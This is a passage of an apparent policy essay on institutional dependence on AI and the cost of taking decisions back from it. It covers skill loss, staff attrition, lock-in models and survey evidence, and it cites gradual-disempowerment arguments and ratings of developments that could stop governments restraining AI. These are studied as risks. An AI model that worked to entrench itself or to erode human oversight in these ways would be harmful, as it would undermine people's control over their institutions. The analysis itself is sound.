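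At the same conference, the surgeon Nabil Chehade said that some lost skills stop mattering. Chehade had once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good argument for letting a skill go, but it assumes that the new technology will stay. If a hospital wants to stop using that technology, it will matter that its surgeons can no longer operate in the old way.

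### Staff who could take the work back

An office can lose the people who know how to do a job quickly, by dismissing them, or slowly, by no longer recruiting because AI does the simple cases on which beginners used to learn. Everyone notices dismissals, but the slower loss is easier to miss. Suppose an office has 100 specialists whose ages are spread evenly over 25-year careers. If it hires nobody, four retire each year, and 60 remain after ten years. Nobody has lost a job or protested, but the youngest specialist is now ten years into a career and the staff have forgotten how to train beginners.

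Two companies have already tried to bring people back. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI system to answer calls, but reversed them within weeks when the workload was higher than expected. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that quality had suffered and the company was recruiting people again.

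These reversals were fairly easy because the bank's staff had barely left and many people can learn to answer customers' questions in a few weeks. A tax authority that had dismissed its experts on the self-employed would find it much harder to replace them, since few other employers train people for that work.

### Institutions that adapt to AI's pace and volume

Once an office works faster, other people plan around the new speed. In the invented intelligence unit from the section on Claude, commanders came to expect three times as many summaries as before. Outsiders can also raise an office's workload without meaning to. If people use AI to write appeals against benefit decisions, a tribunal may receive three times as many appeals. Because the tribunal cannot make appellants stop using AI, giving up its own would mean returning to manual work with a caseload that its old staff never had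 to handle.

Officials may also keep the formal power to decide while losing the ability to judge. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that this happens when approving a polished draft takes less effort than checking the records behind it. Niu compares AI with the court eunuchs of China's Tang dynasty. After an eighth-century rebellion, emperors used eunuchs to send military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and with it much of the power to govern. An AI system has no ambitions of its own, but one that ranks and summarises documents for a minister holds a similar position.

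Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the size of their AI sectors. Niu attributes this to such states dealing with errors internally before the public hears of them, though the same pattern would appear if capable states made fewer errors. If Niu is right, self-undermining feedback will be weak where AI is most deeply embedded, because fewer errors will become public. Robodebt ended only after its victims had discovered the errors and challenged them in court.

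Peterson gives another reason a government might not want to give up AI. To use AI lawfully, an agency needs records, checks and fixed criteria for approving the AI's output. These make ordinary mistakes easier to catch. But a later government that wants to turn the agency against its opponents can study the criteria and revise its decisions until they pass. In an older bureaucracy, it would have had to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. In Peterson's mathematical model, even a well-meaning government may inherit procedures it cannot undo enough to remove the danger. The model has not been tested against real administrations, and any standardised procedure carries some of the same risk.

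### Why dependence on AI might be unusually strong

In the older cases, taking powers back became harder, but the people who wanted to do so kept their political power. British voters could still leave the European Union even after leaving had become very costly. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could also weaken the voters. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and sometimes their military service. If AI supplies most of the labour and much of the security, a government has less reason to listen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the result as an "effectively irreversible process" in which institutions slowly cease to serve human interests. This would be a stronger form of entrenchment than any in Pierson's work, but it is a prediction about AI far more widely used than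 today's.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines the narrower question of which developments could stop governments from restraining the development of more advanced AI. Of 15 such developments, Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The difficult ones include society's dependence on AI together with public support for it. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate losses from restraint become easier to see. Companies build data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, and people grow fond of AI companions. Job losses and misuse could turn public opinion against AI.

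These ratings are Barnett's own judgements and are not calculated from data. To reduce the disruption, Barnett also suggests restricting new models but letting people keep using existing ones. That would spare almost everyone who already depends on AI. Halting further development could therefore be much less disruptive than taking back decisions from systems already in use.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to people who delegate work to AI. The benefit to each person who chooses path A, here delegation, is

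U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r × n_A

- n_A is the number of people who have chosen path A.
- P_A(n_A) is the quality of the results, which depends on that number.
- C_A is the effort the work takes, so dividing by it gives quality per unit of effort.
- r is what each person gains from every other person on the same path, for example because they can share tools and formats.

In Arthur's original model, a path only becomes more attractive as more people take it. Hila also lets quality change. Quality may rise at first, but it falls once the number of users passes a threshold, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

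An invented example shows how this can trap people. A hundred offices choose between delegating and working by hand. Manual work has a quality of 90 and takes 3 units of effort. Delegated work takes 2 units and has a quality of 80, which falls by one point for each office beyond the 40th that delegates. The value of r is 0.25. As in Arthur's model, offices that work by hand also benefit from one another.

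| Offices that delegate | Quality of delegated work | Benefit from delegating | Benefit from working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| 30 | 80 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 40 | 80 | 50 | 45 |
| 70 | 50 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

At first every office does better by hand, so a budget cut, a subsidy or something else has to push the first 30 into delegating. After that, each remaining office gains by joining them, and all 100 end up with a benefit of 35, down from 55. An office that went back alone would get only 30. At least 71 would have to return together before manual work was more beneficial again. A government could order them to return, but by then their staff might no longer produce manual work of quality 90.

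Whether real offices resemble this example depends on how quality changes with the number of users, which Hila does not estimate. Better models could raise quality faster than careless use lowers it. Hila also describes two outcomes without this kind of lock-in. In one, enough people keep checking AI's work to stop blind acceptance from becoming widespread. In the other, institutions require users to disclose how they used AI and where their information came from.

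### Why it might be weaker than it looks

The market for AI models is competitive, so a government that falls out with one supplier can turn to another, as the Pentagon did. AI can also do much of the work of switching. In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's AI assistant had cut the time needed to upgrade a typical Java program from 50 developer-days to a few hours. A similar tool could read an old system's code and write down the rules it follows, so people could apply them again. This would make the technical part of switching easier but could not replace experienced staff.

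Most uses of AI also lack the legal protection that Medicare Advantage has. Congress would have to pass a law to end that programme, whereas a minister can usually let a software contract expire. Robodebt's use of averaging, for example, ended with an announcement. But a law can make an AI system hard to remove without mentioning AI. If a system decides claims in two days, a parliament may shorten the legal deadline from eight weeks to one, and an office that then returned to manual work would regularly break the law.

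Jedlička doubts that society will come to depend on AI without resisting, and argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens AI's position but leave out feedback that weakens it, and treat people as onlookers. Past technologies provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike won limits on studios' use of AI. The people who now risk losing their jobs include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

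The criticism is fair, since a theory of entrenchment has to explain why the losers fail to stop it. But resistance often fails. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Jedlička also expects AI to create its own defenders, including employees of AI companies and of the firms that serve them. These groups could form a well-funded bloc with a common interest in AI's expansion, a dependent constituency much like the insurers and members of Medicare Advantage.

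Dependence on AI seems to form faster than it did in most of the older cases, but it is not yet clear that it becomes stronger. Dependence on a single model has so far been weak enough for a government and a company to overcome within months. Dependence on AI as a whole could be much stronger, because it would combine lost skills, missing staff and larger caseloads. No government has yet tried to reverse it.

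### What people think when they learn of the dependence

Self-undermining feedback could arise if people disliked depending on AI. Wuttke and colleagues tested this with an online survey experiment in Britain, analysing answers from 1,198 people chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might work, one each on tax returns, welfare applications and risk assessment in bail decisions.

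The researchers randomly varied who did the work. In one version, officials processed the cases slowly and with occasional mistakes. In another, AI processed them quickly and cheaply. Three more versions kept the benefits of AI but each added a problem: the state had become dependent on the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody understood how it made them. After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7.

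| Description | Average trust in government | Average sense of lost control | Share who felt a loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 | 45.4% |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 | not reported |
| The same, with dependence | below 3.21 | 5.43 | 81.6% |

Describing the benefits of AI raised trust, but it also increased people's sense of lost control by 0.36 points. Adding a paragraph about the risk of dependence increased that sense by another 0.93 points and reduced trust to below its level under human officials. The other two problems had similar effects. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of people who read about one of the three problems wanted the state to use less AI.

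Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A system that works well spreads, the state comes to depend on it, and people turn against the system once they realise this. The result points to self-undermining feedback because dependence creates opponents, whereas in Pierson's account it mainly creates defenders. However, people would object most when the dependence had become obvious, and by then revocation would already be difficult.

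The paragraph about dependence also described other problems. In the tax version, the authority had laid off many of its auditors, the AI had made systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, and nobody left had the expertise to find the cause. Experts warned that a return to human checks was hardly possible. Readers may have reacted to the layoffs or the errors rather than to the dependence. To isolate the effect of dependence, the researchers could describe a dependent authority whose AI makes no mistakes and whose former auditors have found other work.

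Invented descriptions also cannot show how people behave when they depend on a system. The participants gave up nothing by wanting less AI, whereas a taxpayer used to getting a refund within days would have to wait longer for it, and an accountant who had built a business around instant decisions would lose money. People also rarely receive a paragraph of expert warnings as they come to depend on a system. Support for an unpopular AI system might rise once a government proposed to remove it, as support for the Affordable Care Act did.

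A tax authority could run a more realistic test by letting people choose between a quick decision by AI and a slower one by an official. If many said they wanted less AI but few chose to wait, politicians would have reason to expect resistance to taking the power back from AI, even where polls favoured doing so.

### Keeping revocation affordable

A government that wants to be able to take work back from AI has to pay to keep that option while the AI is working well. The cheapest precaution against skill loss seems to be regular practice without AI, which experts recommended after the Polish study, according to The Decoder. But the Polish doctors performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software in the months after it arrived, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals that are adding safeguards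 to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement, but it is too early to know which safeguards work.

A 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests which skills to practise. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. A useful drill would therefore test judgement as well as routine work. Somebody would also have to measure the results, because nobody would have noticed the fall in detection rates at the Polish clinics if the clinics had not recorded them.

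An office can guard against the loss of staff by keeping a small group that still does the work. Suppose an office needs 100 qualified assessors to manage without AI, and each assessor can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others. The number of assessors then triples every year.

| Assessors retained | Years needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.2 |
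| None | The office must first find trainers elsewhere |

In this invented example, keeping ten assessors costs a third as much as keeping thirty and delays a full return by only a year. With a single assessor, the return would take longer than a four-year term of office. The ten could also handle a random tenth of the cases by hand, which would keep them in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the AI's. Australian officials ignored an early warning about Robodebt from a similar comparison in 2014. No trial has yet shown how small such a group can be, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut it because it looks like duplication.

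There is better evidence for using several suppliers, which made Claude replaceable, and for making data portable. The right to leave can also help customers who stay. In the 1990s American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed provider. Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T reduced its margins on contracts that included toll-free services as this change approached. Since September 2025 the European Union's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they may no longer charge for it. These measures make it easier to change suppliers, but they do little to help an office return work to people.

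When an arrangement has an expiry date, other institutions know it may end, so they have less reason to build their procedures around it. An expiry date can also change who needs a majority. A president can usually keep a permanent power by vetoing any bill to remove it, but needs a majority in both houses to renew one that expires. In March 2020 several American surveillance powers lapsed because Congress had not renewed them.

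Expiry dates often fail when the alternative isn't ready, as with the American subsidy for small-town flights and the British plan to let retained European laws lapse. A legislature could instead renew an AI system only if the office using it had recently done a sample of the work without it and published how long the work took and how many mistakes staff made. Before voting, members would then know roughly how well the office could manage without the system, and whether that ability had declined since the last renewal.
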